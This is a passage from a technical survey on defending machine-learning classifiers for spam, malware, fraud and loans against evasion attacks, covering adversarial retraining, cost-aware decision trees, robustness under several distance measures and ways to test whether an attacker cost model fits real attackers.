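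Sparsity in the data can also help against L∞ attacks. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, note that natural data often has a sparse representation, in which a few components carry most of the information. They exploited this sparsity in a processing step before a linear classifier, and the step reduced the effect of L∞ attacks on handwritten digits.

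### Retraining on successful evasions

When a classifier isn't linear, the defender may have no formula for the attacker's best change. Li and Vorobeychik describe the defender's goal as minimising the loss that remains after every attacker has made their best response to the finished classifier. This is difficult because changing the classifier changes those responses. Their exact method handles linear classifiers on yes-or-no features, but Li and colleagues report that it doesn't scale beyond about 10 to 30 features.

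Li and colleagues' alternative works with any learning algorithm. The defender trains a classifier, computes the attacker's best response for each malicious training example, adds the new responses to the training data and trains again. The process stops when the attacker has no new responses.

At that point, the training data contains the attacker's best response to the final classifier for every malicious example. The training loss includes the loss on all of these responses and on earlier ones, so it is at least as high as the loss the attacker would cause. Retraining therefore minimises an upper bound on the lowest loss any classifier could achieve against this attacker.

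In Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, the spammer could return to words that the filter had stopped associating with spam. Li and colleagues instead keep every past evasion in the training data, so the process must end if there are finitely many possible inputs. In their experiments, it took 5 to 20 rounds.

On Enron emails with 30 yes-or-no features, retraining was nearly as effective as the exact method and much faster. With 2,000 word-frequency features, the retrained classifiers remained accurate even when the cost function assigned low costs to the attacker's changes, while ordinary classifiers did much worse. The main tests used a cost that grows exponentially with L2 distance, but the researchers report similar results for other costs. The guarantee also depends on finding the attacker's best response. A real attacker who searches better could cause more damage than the bound allows.

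### Training with a dollar budget

Kireev and colleagues also train on simulated attacks, but they generate new ones at every training step. Their greedy search is too slow for this, so they replace the set of inputs within the attacker's budget with a larger set that is easier to search.

The defender first converts each input to numbers, using one-hot encoding for categories, and chooses a simplified cost that never exceeds the real one, so every change within the attacker's budget under the real cost is also within budget under the simplified cost. The defender then allows intermediate values, which turns the set of changes within budget into a weighted L1 ball with separate weights for increases and decreases. The simulated attack searches this ball with projected gradient descent (PGD), taking 20 steps in the fraud and loan experiments, and the defender then updates the classifier using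 the altered inputs.

The larger set includes some inputs that no attacker could send, such as a transaction whose card is half one type and half another. Training against such inputs is cautious, but it may reduce accuracy.

The simplest defence is to ignore every feature an attacker could change. A classifier that does this can't be evaded under the assumed attack model, so any other defence is only worthwhile if it is more accurate. Kireev and colleagues compared this classifier's accuracy with that of an undefended classifier.

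| Dataset | Undefended | Changeable features removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter bots, removing these features lowered performance by only 0.2 percentage points, so the researchers didn't test other defences. The fraud and loan data left more room for improvement. The loan data had about 300,000 applications, with 33 features each.

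On the fraud data, attackers could evade the undefended neural network, TabNet, on nearly every example. Their success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that classifier was only 62% accurate.

The defence experiments used TabNet because the training method needs gradients. When Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet against a fixed budget, attackers made substantial profits only by spending more than that budget. A defender who assumed a budget of $10 would therefore be poorly protected against a loan applicant willing to spend $1,000.

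### Budgets based on the attacker's gain

A fixed budget treats a $50 fraud and a $5,000 fraud alike, although the second justifies much more spending. Kireev and colleagues therefore gave each example its own budget:

$$e(x)=\max\big(0,\;\text{gain from }x-\text{required profit}\big)$$

The gain is the transaction amount in the fraud data and the loan size in the loan data. If fraudsters want at least $500 in profit, a $2,000 transaction has a budget of $1,500 and a $300 transaction has a budget of zero. A lower required profit makes the budgets larger and the defence stricter.

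On the fraud data, these defences stopped attackers who required at least as much profit as the defender had assumed. The pattern was similar but less clear on the loan data, where some classifiers trained with a required profit below $500,000 still let through attackers who required more. But even training with a required profit of $1 million, which protects only very large loans, reduced attack success by 40% without affecting accuracy.

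The researchers then tested each defence against the other kind of attacker. Training with gain-based budgets also improved resistance to attackers with a fixed budget. Training with a fixed budget did not reliably help against attackers seeking profit:

- On the fraud data it helped, but at a budget of $30 it reduced accuracy so much that removing the changeable features was better. This is unsurprising, since changing all three of those features costs only $20.30.
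- On the loan data it made little difference, and with a budget of $4,000 the average profit from a successful attack was higher than with no defence. A profit-seeking attacker could easily spend more than that to get a loan.

The increase in average profit doesn't necessarily mean that attackers made more money overall, because the average covers only successful attacks. Suppose attacks on two loans would earn $100,000 and $900,000. If a defence stops only the first, the average rises from $500,000 to $900,000, while the total falls from $1 million to $900,000.

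At the same accuracy, gain-based training consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than fixed-budget training did. Neither method was consistently better against attackers with a fixed budget. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend gain-based budgets when the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

In those experiments, attackers couldn't change their gain. In a further test, fraudsters could raise the transaction amount at a cost of $1 per dollar. Gain-based training still worked better than no defence, but stricter training no longer reliably gave better protection. Some classifiers trained with a high required profit resisted attacks better than those trained with a low one.

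### Cost-aware decision trees

Decision trees have no gradients, so they need a different training method. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) took the attacker's costs into account when choosing each split in the tree.

In one approach, an expert rates the cost of raising and lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating caps the change at a percentage of the feature's maximum value. In a Twitter spam dataset, for example, lengthening the chain of redirects behind a link has negligible cost, and shortening it has low cost. The caps form a box around each training example.

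Chen and colleagues train a decision tree by choosing the split that best separates malicious examples from harmless ones after an attack, whereas an ordinary algorithm chooses the split that best separates them before one. For each possible threshold, they find the examples that an attacker could push to the other side, then place them one at a time on whichever side makes the separation worse. They do this because checking every combination would take too long: 20 such examples have more than a million possible arrangements.

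They illustrate this with six examples. The ordinary threshold classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can move two of them across it, which reduces accuracy to 67%. Another threshold misclassifies one example even without an attack, but the attacker can't move any of the others across it, so its accuracy stays at 83%.

Chen and colleagues first tested the algorithm without expert ratings, using the same L∞ limit for every feature on four standard datasets. The average L∞ change needed to evade the classifier was 2.78 times as large as with ordinary training for boosted trees, and 3.52 times as large for random forests. The boosted-tree average is high largely because the ratio was 5.45 on a dataset of handwritten digits, compared with about 2 on the other three datasets.

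A classifier can also have a large evasion distance because it predicts the same class for nearly every input, which makes it hard to evade but not very useful. On one dataset, the random forest's evasion distance almost quadrupled, and its accuracy was 92.3%. But 90.5% of the test examples belonged to one class, and the forest rarely predicted the other.

The test with expert ratings used links posted on Twitter, about 296,000 for training and 127,000 for testing. The researchers trained 19 classifiers with different caps and calculated the minimum weighted L1 cost of evading each one. The best classifier raised this cost to 10.6 times that of an ordinary classifier. It also had higher accuracy and fewer false alarms than a classifier trained with an earlier robust method that used a uniform L∞ limit. Wider caps generally reduced accuracy and didn't always increase the cost of evasion.

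Chen and colleagues measured the total cost but trained the classifier against a separate cap on each feature's change, which put no limit on the total. The training therefore covered more changes than would fit within an L1 budget just large enough to let any one feature reach its cap. The figure of 10.6 also depends on the expert ratings, because the researchers set the L1 weights in inverse proportion to the caps, which were based on those ratings.

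### Training weights from data

In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks using limits on the change v that they derived mostly from the data. They require $\|\Omega v\|_p\le e$, where Ω is a matrix. A diagonal Ω gives each feature its own weight, while a non-diagonal Ω can also make the limit depend on how features vary together.

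Two of their versions give important features lighter weights, which allows larger changes to them during training. They measure importance by a feature's correlation with the correct label or by its average contribution to the classifier's output. Attacks such as LowProFool give important features heavier weights, but lighter weights make sense in training because they discourage the classifier from depending too heavily on a few features.

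Another version uses the Mahalanobis distance, and a fourth uses expert knowledge to allow changes only to features that attackers can alter.

Erdemir and colleagues tested these on malware, credit risk and social media spam. Their Windows malware data had 2,381 features and 600,000 labelled training examples. The attacks added bytes to real malicious programs without breaking them, and this changed only three groups of features. For a fair comparison, they set the limits so that the training changes had about the same average L2 size for every method.

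All the non-uniform methods outperformed uniform training in all three applications. On Windows malware, the expert version was the best case because the experts knew which features the attacks would affect. A Mahalanobis distance based only on harmless programs usually came closest to it. So data-derived weights can improve a defence when the defender doesn't know what each change would cost the attacker, but they don't measure the total cost of an attack.

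### Robustness under more than one p

A defender may not know which exponent describes the attacker, or may face several attackers with different costs. Robustness under one cost guarantees some robustness under another. A classifier that resists every change with an L1 size of up to C also resists every change with an L∞ size of up to C/D. A classifier that resists every L∞ change of up to C also resists every L1 change of up to C. But these guarantees are often too small to be useful.

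Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that on some data, a classifier can't resist both L1 and L∞ attacks. In their example, one strong feature is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, whose averages differ only slightly between the classes, such as +0.02 and −0.02. A classifier can use the strong feature alone or add up the weak ones.

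| Classifier | Typical margin | L1 cost of evasion | L∞ cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the weak features | 200 | 200 | 0.02 |

An L1 attacker has enough budget to reverse the strong feature but not to change thousands of weak ones. An L∞ attacker can shift all the weak features at once but can't move the strong one far enough to reverse it. Tramèr and Boneh showed that no classifier, linear or not, can do better on average against these two attacks than one that always predicts the same class. Their proof uses an L1 budget of 2 and an L∞ budget of twice the weak features' average, or 0.04 here.

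Spreading the coefficients evenly had no disadvantage in the earlier four-word example because both filters had the same margin. Here, the classifier with evenly spread coefficients has such a low L∞ cost because its margin is much smaller relative to the sum of its coefficients.

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh also measured this tradeoff on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They used an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.84, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

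| Attacks used in training | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Accuracy when the attacker can use either |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| Both, using the more damaging attack on each image | Not compared here | 61.1% |

The classifier trained on L1 attacks was 66.2% accurate against them. If there were no tradeoff, a single classifier could in principle be that accurate against both attacks, about 5 percentage points better than joint training achieved.

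Training against L1 attacks protected against L∞ attacks much better than the reverse, and the budgets may partly explain this. Each image has 3,072 values, so a classifier that resists all L1 changes of up to 7.84 must also resist L∞ changes of up to about 0.65/255, roughly a sixth of the tested L∞ budget. A classifier that resists all L∞ changes of up to 4/255 is guaranteed to resist L1 changes of only up to 4/255, which is 1/500 of the tested L1 budget.

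The result was worse on handwritten digits. With budgets of 10 for L1, 2 for L2 and 0.3 for L∞, a classifier trained on all three kinds of attack was only about 50% accurate when the attacker could choose among them. It had learned to ignore pixel changes below a threshold, which blocks small L∞ changes but also leaves the gradient at zero. Gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks therefore failed during training, but attacks that didn't use gradients showed that larger changes to a few pixels could still fool the classifier.

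Training against one distance can reduce robustness under another. Chen and colleagues note that when Kantchelian and colleagues hardened trees against L0 attacks, the trees became easier to evade under L1 and L2. Chen and colleagues' cost-aware training improved resistance to L1 and L2 attacks.

Comparisons between these defences depend on the strength of the attacks as well as the budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses the same CIFAR10 budgets and suggests that Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points, although Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts for their gradient-based attacks on CIFAR10. But Croce and Hein later used an L1 attack to show that some defences against several distances were weaker than reported.

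An attacker might also combine two kinds of change, for example by using half of an L1 budget and half of an L∞ budget. This doesn't help against a linear classifier, because the drop in score is the average of the drops from the two full attacks and so can't exceed the larger one. On CIFAR10, allowing such mixtures reduced the jointly trained classifier's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L∞ changes with small rotations and shifts reduced another classifier's accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%.

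If the attacker can use both budgets in full, the two drops in score add up. For a linear classifier with equal cost weights, an L∞ budget of 1 − ρ and an L1 budget of ρ together lower the score by exactly Demontis and colleagues' octagonal penalty. They designed that penalty to balance sparsity and security, but it also suits a defender who expects both kinds of change at once.

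## Testing whether the cost model fits real attackers

A defender can compute the minimal adversarial cost exactly and still be wrong about real attackers, because the cost function can misrepresent which changes they can make or what those changes cost them. A computed cost that is too low leads to needless precautions, and one that is too high leaves the defender exposed. The four checks below work best in order, because there is no need to estimate a precise cost for a change that no attacker can make.

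### Building the cheapest input

The defender starts with the lowest-cost feature vectors that pass the classifier and tries to turn each one into a working email, program or transaction. The cost model is wrong if an attempt fails, or if making one change forces others that the vector doesn't include.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space. An attacker who has found a good feature vector often can't work backwards to a program that produces it. They list four limits on real changes:

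- The attacker has only certain changes available, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The altered object must still do its job.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive automatic processing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

They prove that a real evasion exists only if some feature vector evades the classifier within the limits that apply to features, so a defender who rules out every such vector also rules out real evasions. The theorem does not cover the cost of an evasion, and their experiment shows how misleading a cost based on features can be.

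The researchers attacked DREBIN, a linear malware detector for Android apps that uses yes-or-no features such as permissions and web addresses, and Sec-SVM, a version with more evenly spread coefficients. They assumed that the attacker knew both detectors completely. They took pieces of code from harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true, so the new code never ran. They chose each piece for one feature typical of harmless apps, but it brought others with it, because a function call needs its parameters and supporting code. Some of these extra features suggested malware, so the researchers discarded any piece that made an app look more malicious overall.

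Before any tampering, DREBIN caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. The attack then got every one of these apps past the detector that had caught it, not counting apps on which the transplant software crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

Sec-SVM did force the attacker to add more features, as intended. But the attack succeeded just as often, and the apps altered to evade Sec-SVM had overall statistics similar to those of the apps that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort by an Lp distance overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. If one transplant adds 30 features, an unweighted L1 cost counts 30 changes, even though the attacker took only one step.

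*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether training a detector against attacks modelled with a feature-space cost protects it from malicious files that still work. The study used four detectors of malicious PDFs. SL2013 and Hidost record which structural paths a file contains. The two versions of PDFRate use the file's content and metadata, one as numbers and the other as yes-or-no features.

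They retrained each detector on simulated evasions. In one version, the attacker changed features directly, minimising the detector's score plus a multiple of the squared L2 distance. In the other, a program called EvadeML inserted, deleted and swapped objects in real PDFs, ran each variant in a sandbox to check that it was still malicious, and made new variants from the best ones. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find a working evasion.

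| Detector | Original | Retrained on feature changes | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature changes, with conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 100% | 96% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% |

The feature-space model worked well for PDFRate but left SL2013 and Hidost much weaker than retraining on real files did. Tong and colleagues fixed the model by identifying conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. SL2013 has only 8 of these among its 6,087 features, and Hidost has 7 among its 961. The fixed model forbids changes to them, which amounts to giving them infinite weights.

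Statistical importance does not reliably identify the conserved features. The researchers trained a sparse linear classifier that kept eight of SL2013's features, only three of which were conserved. Expert judgement gave mixed results. Protecting only the JavaScript-related features raised SL2013's robustness to 100% but Hidost's to just 53%.

Detectors that had learned to resist EvadeML by retraining on real files mostly scored 0% against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, while those retrained with conserved features scored 100%. The researchers did not turn MalGAN's outputs into PDFs, but they argue this would be easy. The feature-space model covered more kinds of attack because it wasn't tied to one program's methods.

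Even an infinite weight can be wrong, because an attacker may find a way to change the feature. In another attack, the researchers wrote tags such as "/JavaScript" in hexadecimal code, so the files still worked but PDFRate's software no longer recognised the tags. A detector that used only the conserved features then caught none of these files. The version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features, retrained with conserved features, still caught 98% of them because it also used other features.

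These results cover only PDFs and one style of defence. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) examines text, botnets and malware. It also finds that training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, can protect against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. A defender should therefore test the finished classifier on at least some working attacks, preferably made by more than one method.

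### Checking that the costs add up

The defender can next compare the costs of single changes with the costs of combinations. Under L1, a combination of changes to different features should cost the sum of its parts. Under any other finite exponent p, the combination's cost raised to the power p should equal the sum of the single costs, each raised to the power p. If no exponent fits, a weighted Lp formula can't express the attacker's costs.

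A shared set-up fee is one cause. Suppose a spammer pays $10 for a program that disguises words, then $1 for each word it disguises. One word costs $11, two cost $12 and ten cost $20. An L1 cost based on the price of one word predicts $110 for ten. Setting p to about 8 matches the prices of one and two words but predicts $14.69 for ten. The defender can instead charge the fee once for each group of features:

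$$A(x)=\sum_g f_g\,\mathbf{1}[\text{some feature in group } g \text{ changes}]\;+\;\sum_d c_d\,|x_d-x_d^A|$$

Here $f_g$ is the set-up fee for group g, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the fee gives a valid lower bound of $10 for ten words, which may be enough if the attacker gains less than that.

Some tools change several features for one price, as the Android transplants did. Suppose an attacker can edit each of three features by hand for $3, or buy a tool for $5 that changes any or all of them. Changing one feature costs $3, and changing two or three costs $5. L1 weights of $3 would put the cost of changing all three at $9. As with the loan applicant's change of address, the defender can price the actions instead of the features:

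$$A(x)=\min_{S\text{ produces }x}\;\sum_{a\in S}k_a$$

where S is a set of actions and $k_a$ is the price of action a. Finding the cheapest set can be hard, because many combinations of actions may produce the same result. Pierazzi and colleagues used a greedy search. They ranked each piece of code by its total effect on the score, ignoring features the app already had, and added pieces until the app passed.

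A defender who needs L1 for speed can lower the weights until L1 no longer overstates the cost of any combination of changes. In the three-feature example, weights of $1.67 give the correct cost for all three changes together but understate the cost of a single change by 44%.

Other features have to change together. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, gives examples of rules that a valid record must satisfy. Transaction amounts must be positive, each category must have exactly one value, and the fields of a loan may have to agree arithmetically. If an interest-free loan of $12,000 is repaid in 12 instalments of $1,000, a search that treats the fields as independent might cut the instalment to $500 and change nothing else, which produces an impossible record. The defender should let the attacker choose the loan amount and the number of instalments, calculate the instalment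 from them, and apply the cost function only to the two chosen values.

Tong and colleagues give a similar example, in which adding an object to a PDF without other changes also increases the file's size. If the size has its own weight, the model counts that one action twice.

Ben-Tov and colleagues designed their attack to respect database constraints. *FraudBench* describes TabularBench as the closest general benchmark, with specified constraints, attacks that obey them and a leaderboard of classifiers. *TabAttackBench* (2025) is another benchmark for attacks on tabular data. Constraints determine which records can exist, but the defender still has to decide what the valid changes cost.

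When features tend to move together but follow no exact rule, the Mahalanobis distance may fit better. It assigns a high cost to inconsistent changes but still allows them, so it can't replace a strict rule. It also can't represent a fixed set-up cost, because doubling a change always doubles its cost.

### Varying the weights

Once the allowed changes and the form of the cost are right, the defender can test how much the answer depends on uncertain weights. The table uses the earlier filter, which gives 4 points to the product's name, 2 each to "free" and "offer", and 1 to "now", with an email 6 points over the threshold. It varies the weight of one word and keeps the other three at 1.

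| Weight of the product's name | Minimum L1 cost, any amount of change | Minimum L1 cost, each word removable once |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | 81 |
| 8 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The effect of an error in a weight can depend on which changes the model allows. If the spammer can change counts by any amount, raising the weight of the name above 2 does not change the result. If each word occurs once, the spammer has to delete the name whatever its weight, so an error in that weight directly changes the result.

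Raising a weight never lowers the cost of an attack, so two calculations are enough to find the full range of the minimum attack cost, one with every weight at its lowest plausible value and one with every weight at its highest. If the attacker's gain falls within this range, whether the attack is worthwhile depends on which plausible weights are used. Varying one weight at a time shows which weights need more research.

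The defender should also check whether changing the weights changes which of two classifiers is better. The earlier filter with coefficients (6.55, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82) was tailored to a weight of 8 on the name. If the name's real weight is 1, the L1 cost of evading that filter falls from 7.33 to 0.92, while the cost of evading the filter with four equal coefficients stays at 2.67. The tailored filter is better only if the real weight is above about 2.9.

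### When the cost is slightly wrong

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies the damage from wrong cost weights when people, such as loan applicants, alter their features to win approval. The lender must commit to one linear classifier without seeing how applicants respond. Applicants change their features only if approval is worth more to them than the change costs, so the most they can move their score is the largest cost they will accept times the dual norm.

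Their first result applies to any two costs with different weight matrices, however similar. There is some population of applicants for which each cost allows a perfect classifier, but any classifier that is perfect under one cost misclassifies half the applicants under the other.

Suppose unqualified applicants score 49, qualified ones score 51, and the lender believes that each applicant can add up to 10 points. A threshold of 60 separates the groups perfectly, because unqualified applicants can reach only 59 and qualified ones can reach 61. If applicants can really add 12 points, the unqualified reach 61 and the lender approves everyone. If they can add only 8, the qualified reach only 59 and the lender rejects everyone.

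The second of these errors complicates Kireev and colleagues' advice to use a lower bound on the attacker's costs. A lender who underestimates costs expects too much manipulation, sets the threshold too high and rejects qualified people who can't afford to reach it. The advice still serves its original purpose of guaranteeing that attackers can't get through, but it doesn't guarantee overall accuracy, especially when honest people also change their features in response to the classifier.

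Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld chose the population in that proof to be as difficult as possible. They also analyse a more ordinary population, in which the two groups are equally common and their features are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. If the groups' average scores are four standard deviations apart, the paper's formula gives the following error rates.

| Error in predicting how far applicants move their scores | Share of applicants misclassified |
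|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 2.5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 8.0% |
| 2 standard deviations | 25.0% |

A small error in predicting how far applicants will shift their scores does little damage unless they can shift them a long way. A 5% error is only 0.1 standard deviations if they can shift their scores by 2 standard deviations, but it is 2 standard deviations if they can shift them by 40, and a quarter of the decisions are then wrong. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that tiny errors in the weights can cause this when there are many features, some of them very easy to change.

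Features that are cheap to change need the most carefully estimated weights, because the dual norm divides by the weights. If a change costs 1 cent instead of 2, an attacker can make twice as many such changes for the same money, while a one-cent error in a $20 price makes almost no difference.

Their remedy is to train the classifier to minimise the loss under the worst cost in a plausible set, defined by a lower and an upper limit on each weight. Trying every combination of weights would be impossible, but the training loss depends on the cost only through a single number, the dual norm. For a given classifier, the algorithm finds the worst dual norm by sorting the training examples and checking the points where the loss changes slope. The worst value may lie between the two extremes, because more movement can help qualified applicants as well as unqualified ones.

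The algorithm then adjusts the classifier against that worst cost and repeats. A penalty on the dual norm makes the problem convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local solution. After T rounds, the gap between the classifier's worst-case loss and the best achievable one is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. With enough training data, the loss gives an upper limit on the error rate for every cost in the set.

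This limits the damage from uncertainty but can't remove it. In the loan example, if the most applicants can add is somewhere from 8 to 12 points, no single threshold is sure to separate scores of 49 and 51. If the groups scored 40 and 60 instead, any threshold from 53 to 68 would work. A wider range of costs is more likely to include the true cost, but it may leave no accurate classifier. The guarantee doesn't hold if the true cost lies outside the range. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld offer proofs without experiments, so the method's practical benefit is still unknown.

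### Comparing predictions with real evasions

The last check uses evasions that the defender discovers later, for example through customer complaints or disputed payments. After changing a filter's scores, the defender can use the cost model to predict which features attackers will alter next, then compare the prediction with the features they actually alter. If a model with carefully chosen weights doesn't predict these changes better than one with equal weights, the extra detail has added nothing.

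The cost model can also be checked against attackers' profits. If fraudsters keep making a change that the model prices at $400 in order to gain $100, the price is probably too high, or they are spreading a one-off expense over many attacks. It is weaker evidence against the model if a predicted attack never appears, because attackers may not have found it. Choi and colleagues showed that the same behaviour can reflect an attacker's costs or their beliefs about the classifier.

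The data will also omit evasions that nobody reports, and will rarely include the base instance from which to measure the change. In spam filtering, an earlier blocked message from the same campaign may be the closest substitute.

Some field evidence suggests that real attackers don't search for a minimum the way researchers do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that a collaboration between industry and academia, led by Apruzzese, could not identify an attacker who computes gradients to craft real evasions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also reports that Apruzzese and colleagues found no concrete evidence that attackers use gradients to evade intrusion detectors. They consider simple, blind changes more practical because these require no knowledge of the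 detector and no queries.

This evidence concerns how attackers find their changes, not how much those changes cost. A spammer who never computes a gradient may still prefer low-cost edits and find them by trial and error. But if attackers stop at the first change that works, their cost will often exceed the minimal adversarial cost, so the minimum is a lower bound on their cost rather than a forecast of it.

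Kireev and colleagues estimate attackers' spending from darknet market prices, assuming that a bot operator buys both accounts and interactions there. These are sellers' prices, not records of what attackers paid to evade a particular classifier. An attack using $20 payment cards could cost $20 or $200, depending on how many cards the fraudster uses before a transaction gets through.
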